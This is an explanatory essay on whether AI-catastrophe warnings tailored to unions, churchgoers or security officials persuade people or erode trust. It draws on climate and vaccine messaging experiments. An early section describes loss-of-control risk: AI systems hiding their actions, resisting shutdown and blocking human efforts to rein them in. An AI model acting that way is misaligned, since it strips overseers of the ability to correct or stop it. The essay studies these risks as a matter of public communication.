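# When tailored warnings about AI catastrophe backfire and when they build trust

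## What does it mean to tailor a warning, and what counts as backfiring?

A warning about AI catastrophe is a public statement that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or mass death. These warnings come from academics, campaign groups and, increasingly, people who build the systems. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers listed on ControlAI's campaign page *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

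People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe adjust what they say to suit their audience. A union meeting, a congregation and a defence ministry have different worries. Campaigners on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food have tailored their messages in the same way for decades. The adjusted message sometimes persuades people, but it can also leave them unmoved, push them toward the opposite view, or make them lose trust in the speaker.

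### What the warnings describe

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems act against human interests and nobody can stop them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for it. A system must be able to undermine human control, for instance by hiding what it does, planning over long periods and blocking attempts to rein it in. It must also tend to use that ability harmfully, which is more likely if the system is "misaligned", meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society want. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus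 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the evidence so far concerns component abilities such as resisting shutdown, and does not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do great harm, with the system doing what they ask. Someone trying to make a biological weapon can ask for instructions, and ask again when a laboratory procedure fails. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several large developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. People dispute how much danger AI adds, since an attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Cyberattacks are the other standard case. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI to write malicious code, though defenders can use the same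 tools to find and repair weak points first.

Losing control of AI and an engineered pandemic could both stop short of extinction. Humanity could lose control of AI and survive in a diminished state, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. An engineered pandemic could kill millions and leave billions alive. Even people who seem to be giving the same warning may differ on whether they mean extinction. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, warned the same week of an irreversible loss of control in which "most people could die". Near-term harms that people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or danger to children, are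 even further from extinction.

### Segmentation, tailoring and moral reframing

Segmentation means dividing the public into groups by their attitudes, values or behaviour. A campaigner might separate people who already fear AI from people who have never thought about it. The campaigner can then fit a message to a subgroup, which *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment* (Niederdeppe, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) calls targeting, or to an individual, which it calls tailoring. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008) lists the techniques of tailoring as personalisation (such as using the reader's name), feedback (telling readers something about their own habits) and content matching (choosing the arguments that suit the reader).

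A looser definition of tailoring is more useful for AI warnings. It covers any change to a message's content, emphasis or speaker to suit one group or person, because a speech in a union hall and a letter to one senator raise the same questions. Sending one unchanged leaflet only to the people most likely to read it is segmenting without tailoring.

Moral reframing is a kind of tailoring that argues for a position using values the audience is thought to hold already. The paper *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) draws on a theory that sorts moral concerns into five "foundations". American liberals rely most on care and fairness, while conservatives rely more than liberals do on loyalty, authority and sanctity. So an advocate of same-sex marriage who wants to reach conservatives would say that gay Americans are proud and patriotic, instead of making the usual argument that they deserve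 equal rights. An AI campaigner could likewise emphasize suffering to liberals and national defense to conservatives.

Feinberg and Willer offer two explanations of why this might work. One is that people find it hard to dismiss an argument built on their own convictions. The other is that the argument makes the speaker seem like a member of the listener's group, and so someone to trust. The second explanation should worry campaigners from outside the group, because listeners who trust them as fellow members may later discover that they aren't.

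### What a speaker can change

Speakers can tailor a warning to an audience by changing which topic they stress, which values they appeal to, who delivers it, and what they say they believe.

Stressing a topic means choosing which true things to mention first and at length. Someone who fears both extinction and mass unemployment can open with jobs at a union meeting without saying anything false. But a speaker who cares little about jobs and chose the topic because it polled well misleads the audience about their motives, even if every statement is true. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and a critic of these warnings, objects to roughly this in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he criticises organisations that survey the public for whatever messages will turn people against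 AI.

An atheist can honestly tell a religious listener "Your faith teaches that life is a gift", but would be lying if they said "Our faith teaches". Feinberg and Willer note that even the honest version can feel unethical to the person making it, who may worry about strengthening values they reject. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, treat this as a worry about integrity. Many cases are easier because the setting supplies most of the tailoring. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, a speaker describes going to Washington to build a coalition with the American right. The session was called "AI and the American Soul", but the talk's title, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", would have suited any audience.

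Campaigners can tailor a warning by changing who delivers it and leaving the text alone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, launched a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice among the signatories. Someone who would ignore two of them may listen to the third. This kind of tailoring is honest as long as each messenger believes the text.

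The professed belief is the claim itself, together with any odds and dates the speaker attaches to it. If a speaker tells one audience that extinction is likely this decade and tells another the same week that it is a remote possibility, at least one audience has heard a falsehood, unless the speaker changed their mind in between. Changing the topic, the values appealed to or the messenger does not automatically involve a falsehood, because a speaker can do any of these honestly or dishonestly. Leaving out a number is a choice of emphasis, unlike giving each audience a different number.

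### What people mean by "backfire"

People say that a message backfired when it did nothing, when it moved its audience the wrong way, or when it made the audience think less of the speaker. Only the second should be called backfiring. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) write that a correction of a false belief backfires only if people end up believing the falsehood more than they did before, or more than similar people who saw no correction. They distinguish this from cases in which people change their minds and then drift back. By the same standard, if a warning makes someone worry about AI for only a few days, its effect has faded, which is different from backfiring.

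To detect any of these failures, a researcher has to know what people would have thought without the message. The usual method is to assign people at random either to read the warning or to join a control group that does not, and then to ask everyone the same questions. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, make the logic exact. In a version simplified for a warning, let Yᵢ(warning) be the concern that person i would report after reading it, and Yᵢ(control) the concern that the same person would report without it. The effect on that person is

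τᵢ = Yᵢ(warning) − Yᵢ(control)

and the warning backfires on that person if τᵢ is below zero. Nobody can observe both quantities for one person, so researchers estimate averages.

A warning can raise average concern while backfiring on some people. Suppose it raises the concern of 700 people by 4 points on a 100-point scale and lowers the concern of 300 others by 6 points. Average concern rises by (2,800 − 1,800) / 1,000, or one point. If the 300 were all sceptics at the outset, a researcher who had asked about attitudes beforehand could find the backfire by analysing the sceptics separately. The backfire stays hidden when the people affected have nothing measurable in common. Guess and Coppock conclude that an experiment can demonstrate backfire but can never prove its absence.

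A warning can also seem to backfire when it hasn't. Swire-Thompson and colleagues warn that single survey questions give noisy answers and that extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time, which is called regression to the mean. Suppose the most worried people in a sample average 90 on the first survey and 84 after reading a warning. If equally worried people in the control group also fell from 90 to 84, the warning didn't cause the drop. The safest design therefore surveys both groups before and after, with several questions for each attitude.

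A finding of "no effect" needs careful interpretation, because a small experiment can easily miss a small effect. Niederdeppe and colleagues also distinguish having an effect from being effective. If 44% of people complete a healthy-eating programme and the organisers wanted 60%, the programme may well have changed behaviour but still missed its goal.

Trust loss is a fall in the belief that a speaker is honest and competent, and a survey about AI will not pick it up unless it also asks about the speaker. Researchers can treat trust as an outcome in its own right. In *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026), the plan is to compare twenty messages with one control group on the same trust questions. (A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many messages on the same outcomes.)

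*Correcting vaccine misinformation* surveys people before the message, straight after it and a week later, which is enough to detect a belief that fades. This schedule may miss a loss of trust that begins only when people learn that other audiences heard something different. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) describes similar delayed damage to public health messages when readers found out afterwards that AI had helped make them. A proper test of a tailored warning would bring people back later and show some of them the version written for somebody else.

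Believing a claim is different from trusting the speaker, so a message can succeed at one and fail at the other. A churchgoer may be persuaded by a warning about AI, then find a video of the speaker mocking religion, and keep fearing AI while ignoring everything else the speaker says. A blunt warning may change nobody's mind at first but earn the speaker a reputation for candor. An experiment that surveys people only right after the warning would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure, because it would miss the later changes in trust.

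### One claim, three audiences

The claim "AI could cause human extinction" contains an event (everyone dies), a cause (AI) and a degree of confidence ("could", which is weak and gives no date). A tailored version keeps the claim if all three are unchanged. The examples below tailor it for a union member, a churchgoer and a security official, each paired with a version that changes at least one of the three.

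| Audience | Change of emphasis | Change of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Union member | "AI could kill every one of us, and no worker got a vote on taking that risk. Unions have made employers deal with deadly hazards before." | "AI could wipe out your trade." |
| Churchgoer | "AI could end human life, which your faith teaches you to protect." | "AI could cost us our souls." |
| Security official | "AI could kill everyone, including the population you are there to defend, whichever country builds it." | "A hostile state could use AI to make a weapon that kills millions." |

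The middle column changes only the topic and values. The messenger could change too, with a union officer or a pastor reading the text. Such people are available, since SpaceWar lists the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the signers of a March 2026 joint declaration on AI.

The sentences in the right-hand column are harder to object to, because each may be true and the speaker may believe it. The union version replaces extinction with a near-term harm. The church version replaces death with a spiritual loss, and is vague enough that a listener could read almost anything into it. The security version is the most tempting because it still sounds like a catastrophe, but it reduces the number of victims from everyone to millions and changes the cause from loss of control to misuse. The claim "AI could cause human extinction" leaves room for misuse, so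 a speaker who fears an extinction-level plague could say so without departing from it. But if the speaker's real fear is loss of control, changing the cause matters because the remedies differ. An official who fears a hostile state's weapon may want to build powerful AI faster, while one who fears that nobody can control such a system has a reason to want it built later, or never.

A speaker can still add worries about jobs, souls or hostile states to the warning, as long as extinction stays in. The warning fails when those worries replace extinction, and an experimenter can miss that too. If a survey measured only how worried union members were about AI, "AI could wipe out your trade" would probably count as a success. To test the warning, the survey should measure whether they now think AI could kill everyone.

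## Does dividing the public into audiences make climate messages work better?

Researchers have spent more than a decade testing whether climate warnings work better when campaigners fit them to an audience. The best recent experiments suggest that they mostly don't, although there are still good reasons to divide the public into groups. This may be surprising, given how far apart Democrats and Republicans are on climate policy. In March 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 American adults, and 87% of Democrats but 31% of Republicans supported more US climate policy, as Insurance Journal reported in *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Pew has asked about this for ten years, and the gap has never been smaller than 51 points.

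### Global Warming's Six Americas

The best-known division of the public on climate is based on people's attitudes to the issue, not their party. In the autumn of 2008, a team from George Mason University and Yale surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,164 US adults. *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2011) describes how the team used the answers to sort people into six groups.

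Maibach and colleagues took 36 measures of each person, covering beliefs about global warming, involvement in the issue, behaviour such as contacting officials or turning down the thermostat, and opinions about what government, companies and citizens should do. They then ran a latent class analysis, a statistical method that assumes the population is a mixture of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. The method estimates which patterns and group sizes best account for the answers people gave, but researchers have to choose how many groups to look for. Maibach and colleagues considered only five, six or seven, to keep the result practical for campaigners, and judged six best.

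| Segment | Share in 2008 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 18% | Convinced that warming is real, human-caused and urgent; already changing their own habits |
| Concerned | 33% | Convinced that it is serious, but less involved and less likely to act |
| Cautious | 19% | Think it is a problem, but are less certain and feel no personal threat |
| Disengaged | 12% | Have hardly thought about it and say they could easily change their minds |
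| Doubtful | 11% | Split between yes, no and don't know; many blame natural changes |
| Dismissive | 7% | Mostly believe it is not happening and needs no response |

The six groups cover a continuous range from most to least worried, and the boundaries between them are drawn for convenience. Attention to the issue doesn't rise steadily with worry. The Dismissive reported thinking about global warming slightly more than the Concerned did, and far more than the Disengaged.

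Maibach and colleagues tested the groups by using them to predict support for nine specific policies, such as a higher petrol tax and stricter fuel standards. Age, income, education and other demographics explained 1% of the variation in support, political ideology explained 12%, and segment explained 41%. The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the 36 measures behind the segments already included opinions about how much the country should do. Still, a campaigner can predict someone's support for these policies much better from their segment than from their political ideology.

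Sorting people into groups also takes fewer questions than it used to. The full set of 36 questions put 91% of the original respondents in the right group, and a set of 15 put 84% there. George Mason University's *Global Warming's Six Americas* now offers a four-question version, which asks how worried people are, how important the issue is to them, and how much harm they expect to themselves and to future generations. *The Five Canadas of Climate Change* reports that researchers have adapted the model for India, Australia, Germany, Singapore, the Netherlands and New Zealand, but that some scholars have doubts about segmentation as a marketing tool.

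Campaigners use the groups to decide whom to approach and what to talk about. Maibach and colleagues suggested that organisations seeking new laws should go to the Alarmed, because only about one in four of them had contacted an elected official in the past year. Those wanting to change markets should go to the Concerned, who were numerous and said they intended to reward greener companies. Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal later advised, in *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024*, talking to the Alarmed and Concerned about solutions, and to the Cautious and Doubtful about the evidence and how many scientists accept it. Other organisations simplify the scheme. For Everett (2026), in *Communicating about Climate and Clean Energy in an Age of Affordability*, the polling firm Embold Research sorted 3,210 registered voters into Skeptics, Persuadables and Persuadeds, interviewed 15 people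 from the three groups, and then used a second national survey to test what it had learned.

The groups change size, so campaigners have to keep measuring them. The Alarmed made up 15% of Americans in 2013 and 28% in 2023, according to George Mason University, and Leiserowitz and colleagues found 26% a year later.

None of this shows that tailored messages persuade better. The survey measures what people already think, not how much a given message would change their minds. Even if groups respond differently to messages, a campaigner may have no reason to tailor them. Suppose a message about scientific agreement raises concern by 4 points among the Concerned and 2 among the Doubtful, while a message about health raises it by 3 points and 1 point. The Concerned respond more strongly to both messages, but the one about scientific agreement works better for each group, so the campaigner should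 send it to everyone. Tailoring helps only if the best message differs between groups.

### The case for tailoring

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's theory of moral reframing predicts that messages persuade people better when they appeal to the audience's own values. In 2013 they tested this on environmental arguments. They had noticed that environmentalists mostly talk about harm, which in their theory matters more to liberals. So they wrote one short opinion piece about the harm people do to nature and another about filth and contamination, which appealed to the value of purity. Conservatives who read the purity piece expressed environmental attitudes close to those of liberals.

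In 2016 Christopher Wolsko and colleagues presented protecting the environment as a patriotic duty, a matter of respecting authority and a way to defend nature's purity. Loyalty, authority and purity are often called the "binding" moral values because they hold groups together. Conservatives shifted substantially towards environmentalism after reading this message, while liberals changed little.

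Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested tailored messages outside the laboratory. For a month, they ran online videos in two congressional districts, using speakers that Republicans were likely to trust, such as evangelicals and retired military people, according to The Journalist's Resource's *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views*. Grist reported that an advertising company used statistical models to find conservatives with moderate views on climate and showed them the videos as often as it could. The researchers surveyed 1,600 residents before and after the campaign. *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) reports that Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points, and that more of them accepted that people were causing it.

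This is good evidence that advertising can change Republicans' beliefs outside a survey. It is weaker evidence for tailoring, because the researchers did not run a generic climate advertisement for comparison. The videos combined a chosen audience, a chosen messenger and a month of repetition, and any of these could have caused the change. The videos also persuaded some Democrats, The Journalist's Resource noted, which fits poorly with the idea that they worked because they were tailored to Republicans.

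### What happened when others repeated the experiments

In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (2023), Kim and colleagues tested one message for each of the "binding" morals of loyalty, authority and purity. They first checked with 96 people that each message conveyed the intended value. Then they showed 705 American adults either one of the three or an ordinary environmental message. The binding messages did no more than the ordinary one to narrow the political gap in people's intentions to conserve or their willingness to receive more information. Kim and colleagues had preregistered the study, meaning they published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which prevents researchers from searching the results for something that worked.

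Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated Wolsko's experiment, also with a preregistered plan, in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*. In both studies, appeals to conservative values failed to bring conservatives closer to liberals. FORRT's public catalogue of replications lists the attempt as a failure under *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*.

*Green and Good?* (2025) tested climate messages built on five different moral values with 715 American adults, who also reported which values they held. Participants whose message matched their values did not rate it as more effective or support climate policy more, but those who received a mismatched message rated it as less effective. If that is right, tailoring a message to an audience's values doesn't help, and it makes the message seem less effective when the campaigner guesses those values wrong.

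Moral reframing normally assumes that a person's politics reveal their values, so a conservative gets the purity message. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in three experiments with 3,455 people, comparing it with finding out what each participant valued most. Most liberals and most conservatives gave the same answer, care and compassion. Messages based on a person's top value modestly raised outcomes such as concern, support for policy and the belief that action would help, among people of all political views. When the message was based on a wrong guess, it backfired among moderates and conservatives.

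A little arithmetic shows how damaging this is to tailoring by party. Say that a correct guess gains G points, a wrong guess loses L points, and the campaigner guesses correctly for a share p of the audience. Guessing helps on average only if

pG − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L / (G + L)

If matching a message to a person's values helps as much as a mismatch hurts, the campaigner has to guess right for more than half the audience for tailoring to work. If care comes first for most conservatives, purity comes first for fewer than half of them. Sending every conservative a purity message would then lose support overall, while appealing to everyone's compassion would gain it. Environmentalists were already appealing to compassion before they were advised to change their message. The real gain and loss may differ in size, and a campaigner who could ask each person about their values would do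 better still, though few campaigns can.

Tailoring hasn't done much for trust either. In 2025 Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens found that messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists, according to the plan for *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*.

### The ten most-cited messages, side by side

Findings from separate experiments are hard to compare because each team uses its own participants, questions and control group. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* by testing rival strategies side by side. They first tried to reproduce the effects of three highly cited strategies in five smaller studies with 3,216 people, and found only limited evidence that any of the three was persuasive. They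 then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, measuring environmental attitudes and behaviour.

The design deserves some trust. A journal accepted the plan in August 2023 based on its methods, so the team could not quietly drop a disappointing result. Voelkel's co-authors include Feinberg, Willer and P. Sol Hart, whose earlier findings on moral framing and backfire helped start the debate.

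Six of the ten messages changed several preregistered attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Messages about the scientific consensus did most to strengthen the belief that the world has warmed over the past century, according to the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment's *How to talk about climate change across political divides*. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages* reports that the successful version of the consensus message also warned readers about fake debates meant to make the science look unsettled, and that a message about protecting the purity of American land did well too.

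Persuasiveness varied little between Democrats and Republicans. Voelkel and colleagues say this contradicts theories that predict targeted messages will work differently on different groups. None of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes. The strongest messages changed several possible causes at once, so the team could not say why the successful ones worked.

Four points is small next to a partisan gap of 56. Willer, who had argued for moral reframing for years, told Stanford that advocates "should be realistic about the modest effects" of a single short message. He added that he was open to finding that psychological techniques don't help change opinion on climate at all.

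The purity message did well here after doing badly in the replications, but the two results are compatible. Kim and colleagues asked whether binding messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than an ordinary environmental message would. A purity message can be persuasive and still fail that test if it moves liberals as much as conservatives or works no better than the ordinary message. Purity may be a good argument for protecting nature without being especially persuasive to conservatives.

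### A second megastudy, with some support for tailoring

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for tailoring. They invited experts to submit ways of encouraging climate activism and tested 17 of these methods on 31,324 Americans, against a control group that received nothing. Many of the methods involved more than reading. For the purity method, participants read about pollution tainting the country's sacred landscapes and were then invited to write about whether those places should be kept pure.

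The best method overall, which made no appeal to party, had participants read about successful climate campaigns and how good it feels to take part, then write about such experiences. This raised public advocacy, such as agreeing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. The purity method was close behind, and it raised real donations by 7% of the possible range. It also produced the largest increase in financial advocacy among Republicans, on whom most of the other methods had little effect. Appealing to patriotism did the most to get people to write to their representatives. It multiplied the odds of writing a letter by 1.27, which implies an increase from 41% of participants in the control group to about 47%.

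Goldwert and colleagues found that, on some measures, the method that worked best for Republicans differed from the one that worked best for Democrats. Tailoring depends on such differences, but this evidence for them is weak. The comparisons between parties were exploratory, and picking the best of 17 methods separately for each party will often produce two different winners by chance alone. It is also unknown whether the effects lasted, because only a quarter of participants answered a follow-up survey two weeks later.

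The two megastudies also differ in their results on donations, which none of the messages tested by Voelkel and colleagues increased. The most likely explanation is the amount of effort participants made. Writing a paragraph about a sacred landscape is a stronger experience than reading one, and Voelkel and colleagues describe their messages as short-form. If so, campaigners would gain more from getting people to take part than from dividing them into audiences.

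*The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (Anthropocene, 2024) describes an earlier megastudy in which nearly 250 researchers compared climate messages among more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The effects varied with people's existing beliefs and from country to country. They also depended on what the message was meant to achieve. Goldwert and colleagues note that writing a letter to a future generation did most to raise support for climate policy, whereas stirring up negative emotions did most to make people share information online. Nothing persuaded people to do a tedious task to plant trees.

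### Do climate warnings backfire?

Two small studies left climate campaigners with a lasting fear that their messages could backfire. In a 2012 study of 240 adults, Hart and Nisbet used fictional news stories about the health effects of climate change on different groups of people. The effect of identifying with the victims differed by party. Some Republicans who read the stories were less willing to support climate policy than Republicans who had not, which Hart and Nisbet called a boomerang effect.

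In 2011, Feinberg and Willer reported a similar effect of dire messages. They gave 97 students an article on global warming that ended with either devastation or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending. In a smaller second experiment, participants who were prompted to think of the world as just before watching an alarming video became more sceptical and less willing to cut their own emissions. Feinberg and Willer proposed that a catastrophe which harms innocent people, including children, contradicts the belief that people get what they deserve, so some people protect that belief by doubting the catastrophe.

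Dire messages have fared better since 2011. Goldwert and colleagues tested a message that combined frightening predictions, injustice to the poor and the old, and hope of a remedy. It was less effective than the most successful methods, which is a much milder failing than backfiring. A University of Geneva team that pooled research on climate messages found that emotional ones motivate more action, according to Muser Press' *Emotional climate messages motivate more action* (2026), though emotion includes hope as well as dread. The 2011 lesson that still holds is a narrow one, against leaving the audience with no way out.

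The dispute over consensus messages, which report how many experts agree, has produced better evidence. Some researchers found that these messages cause reactance, the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. Ma and colleagues reported in 2019 that Republican and Independent climate sceptics felt more reactance after reading a consensus message, and that those who felt it supported climate policy less. Others replied that the reactance was slight or absent. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pointed out that both sides had neglected the more useful question of how the messages affect people's opinions, since a message can irritate people and still persuade them.

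Rode and colleagues pooled 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants, all of which compared a consensus message with no message. They reported the result as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups by the amount that individuals vary:

g ≈ (average with the message − average without it) / standard deviation

The pooled result was g = 0.09, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.13. Hedges' g expresses an effect in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average.

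If people rate their concern on a 100-point scale and the standard deviation is 25 points, a g of 0.09 means the message raised average concern by 2.25 points. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message is about as concerned as someone at the 54th percentile of those who didn't. Likewise, if 500 in every 1,000 people who didn't see the message are concerned enough to support some policy, about 536 in 1,000 of those who saw it would be. That increase is worth having for a campaign that reaches millions, if the effect lasts and holds outside a survey, but it would be too small to notice in a conversation with one voter.

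The estimate was 0.11 for liberals, 0.08 for moderates and 0.06 for conservatives. The difference between liberals and conservatives could be due to chance, but Rode and colleagues caution that 20 experiments are too few to detect a modest difference between the parties. For conservatives the plausible range ran from −0.003 to 0.13, and the bottom of that range is a loss of less than a tenth of a point on the same 100-point scale. Other types of climate message, which they pooled separately, gave 0.08 for both liberals and conservatives. So the average conservative does not turn against climate action after hearing a climate message, although some individuals may, and particular situations might still cause it.

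The early experiments misled people because their samples were too small. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 requires about 1,900 people in each group. Hart and Nisbet had 240 people in total, and Feinberg and Willer had 97 students. In samples that small, only a big difference can look statistically significant, so published findings tend to be exaggerated. Small samples also limit the failed replications. If Kim and colleagues divided their 705 participants equally among four messages, they had about 176 per group, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.3 but not one of 0.09. They showed that binding messages don't have the large effects first claimed for them, but a small benefit is still possible.

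That leaves Reinero and colleagues' experiments as the most worrying recent sign of backfire on climate. The backfire came from tailoring messages to wrong guesses about people's values, though campaigners had adopted tailoring to avoid provoking people.

### Choosing whom to reach, and through whom

Segmentation is still useful for deciding where to spend effort. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) re-examined 17 methods of encouraging climate action and found no statistically significant backfire among conservatives or sceptics. Among very conservative people, five methods clearly increased the intention to act. Among people who doubted climate change, none clearly did, and 11 of the 17 estimates were slightly below zero. Sinclair and colleagues warn that their sample contained few firm deniers, and their formal tests found no reliable difference between groups.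 But the pattern suggests that campaigners should worry less about people's politics than about whether they accept that the problem exists.

Dividing the public by party misses people who are open to persuasion. In Pew's 2026 survey, nearly half of right-leaning Americans under 30 said the country was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those over 50. Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises campaigners, reports that a review of 76 climate persuasion tests found people equally persuadable across the political spectrum. The Lab recommends using voter data to find persuadable people in both parties, then repeating the message. This approach selects an audience without tailoring the message, so it avoids the risk of misjudging people's values, though they may resent learning that a campaign picked them out.

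Convincing more people that the climate is changing may not be the best use of a campaign's money. Sinclair and colleagues note that 73% of Americans already believe it is and about 14% deny it, while many believers do nothing about it. According to George Mason University, most of the Alarmed don't know what they or anyone else can do. Stories of successful campaigns, which worked best in Goldwert and colleagues' study, show them what people can do. A campaigner can reasonably give the Alarmed these stories and give the Cautious the evidence for warming, because the two groups lack different information.

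Segments can also help a campaigner choose what to ask for. Maibach and colleagues asked the Dismissive to rate policies from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). A higher petrol tax scored 1.37, but funding research into renewable energy scored 2.96. A campaigner could win the Dismissive's support for the research without first persuading them that the planet is warming.

Evidence that the choice of messenger matters is limited. The most encouraging case is Goldberg and colleagues' study, which used evangelicals and retired soldiers as messengers, but a proper test would also have actors or scientists read the same script to a comparable audience. Until someone runs that test, the argument for trusted messengers rests mostly on common sense and the practical advantage that a pastor can get a hearing in places where a climate scientist can't.

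Campaigners cannot reuse climate segments for other issues. *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments* found that climate sceptics can be vaccine enthusiasts. Anyone who wants to divide the public by its opinions of AI has to survey people about AI.

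## Do vaccine messages earn more trust when they admit bad news?

Climate researchers have mostly measured whether a message changes minds, and less often whether it changes what people think of the speaker. Vaccine researchers have measured both, because a health agency that persuades people to take one vaccine soon needs them to believe what it says about the next. Their experiments suggest that speakers often gain some trust by admitting bad news, mainly among people who already had doubts, but sometimes persuade fewer people as a result. Bad news means any true fact that weakens the speaker's case. A health agency might admit that a vaccine has a side effect, and someone warning of AI catastrophe might admit that many experts think one is unlikely.

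### Correcting the autism myth

The fear that accurate information can do harm is based largely on one trial with American parents. In *Effective messages in vaccine promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,759 parents to a control group or to one of four messages about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. One message, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, explained the lack of evidence that the vaccine causes autism. The other three focused on the diseases, using a plain description, photographs of sick children, or the story of a baby who nearly died of measles.

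None of the four messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. The autism message weakened belief in the myth that vaccines cause autism, but it lowered the intention to vaccinate among parents with the least favourable view of vaccines. Parents who saw the photographs became more likely to believe in the autism link, and those who read the story became more likely to believe in serious side effects.

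Nyhan and Reifler (2015) reported a similar split over the myth that the flu vaccine can give people the flu. Correcting the myth reduced belief in it, but people who worried most about side effects became less willing to have the vaccine. This may be because people who lose one reason for refusing a vaccine fall back on others they already had.

Later researchers have struggled to find such effects. Haglin (2017), in *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect*, repeated the flu study with new participants and saw no backfire. Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, reported that common ways of debunking vaccine myths could strengthen belief in them. But when Ecker and colleagues repeated that work in 2023, none of the messages left people believing more myths than the control group did, or more than they had believed beforehand.

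Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran a broader test on politics, published in 2019. They showed Americans statements by politicians, followed by corrections. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that the corrections shifted liberals' factual beliefs on 85% of the issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%. No issue produced a backfire in any of the three groups.

Corrections rarely strengthen the false beliefs they target. The trial with parents is still a concern, because its correction improved what parents believed but had a troubling effect on what some of them intended to do. That effect appeared in one part of a sample already divided into five groups of about 350 parents, though, so it is open to the same doubt as the small early climate experiments. Speakers have little reason to withhold a correction for fear of backfire, but they should not expect a corrected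 belief to change a decision.

### Vague reassurance and open bad news

Vaccine advocates can easily correct a myth because the facts support them, but deciding what to say is harder when the facts are unwelcome. In 2021, reports of very rare but potentially fatal blood clots after the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines gave officials a reason to say as little as possible.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. The experiments compared vague, reassuring messages with open ones that disclosed either good or bad features of a vaccine. They measured whether people would accept the vaccine, trusted the health authorities, and endorsed conspiracy theories.

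*Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, from Aarhus University, reports that openness about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to be vaccinated but raised their trust in the health authorities. Support for the vaccine rose when messages openly gave neutral or positive facts.

Vague reassurance did not increase vaccine acceptance, lowered trust, and led more people to endorse conspiracy theories. An official whose vaccine has a rare side effect can only choose between admitting the problem and being vague about it, and Petersen and colleagues detected no benefit from being vague.

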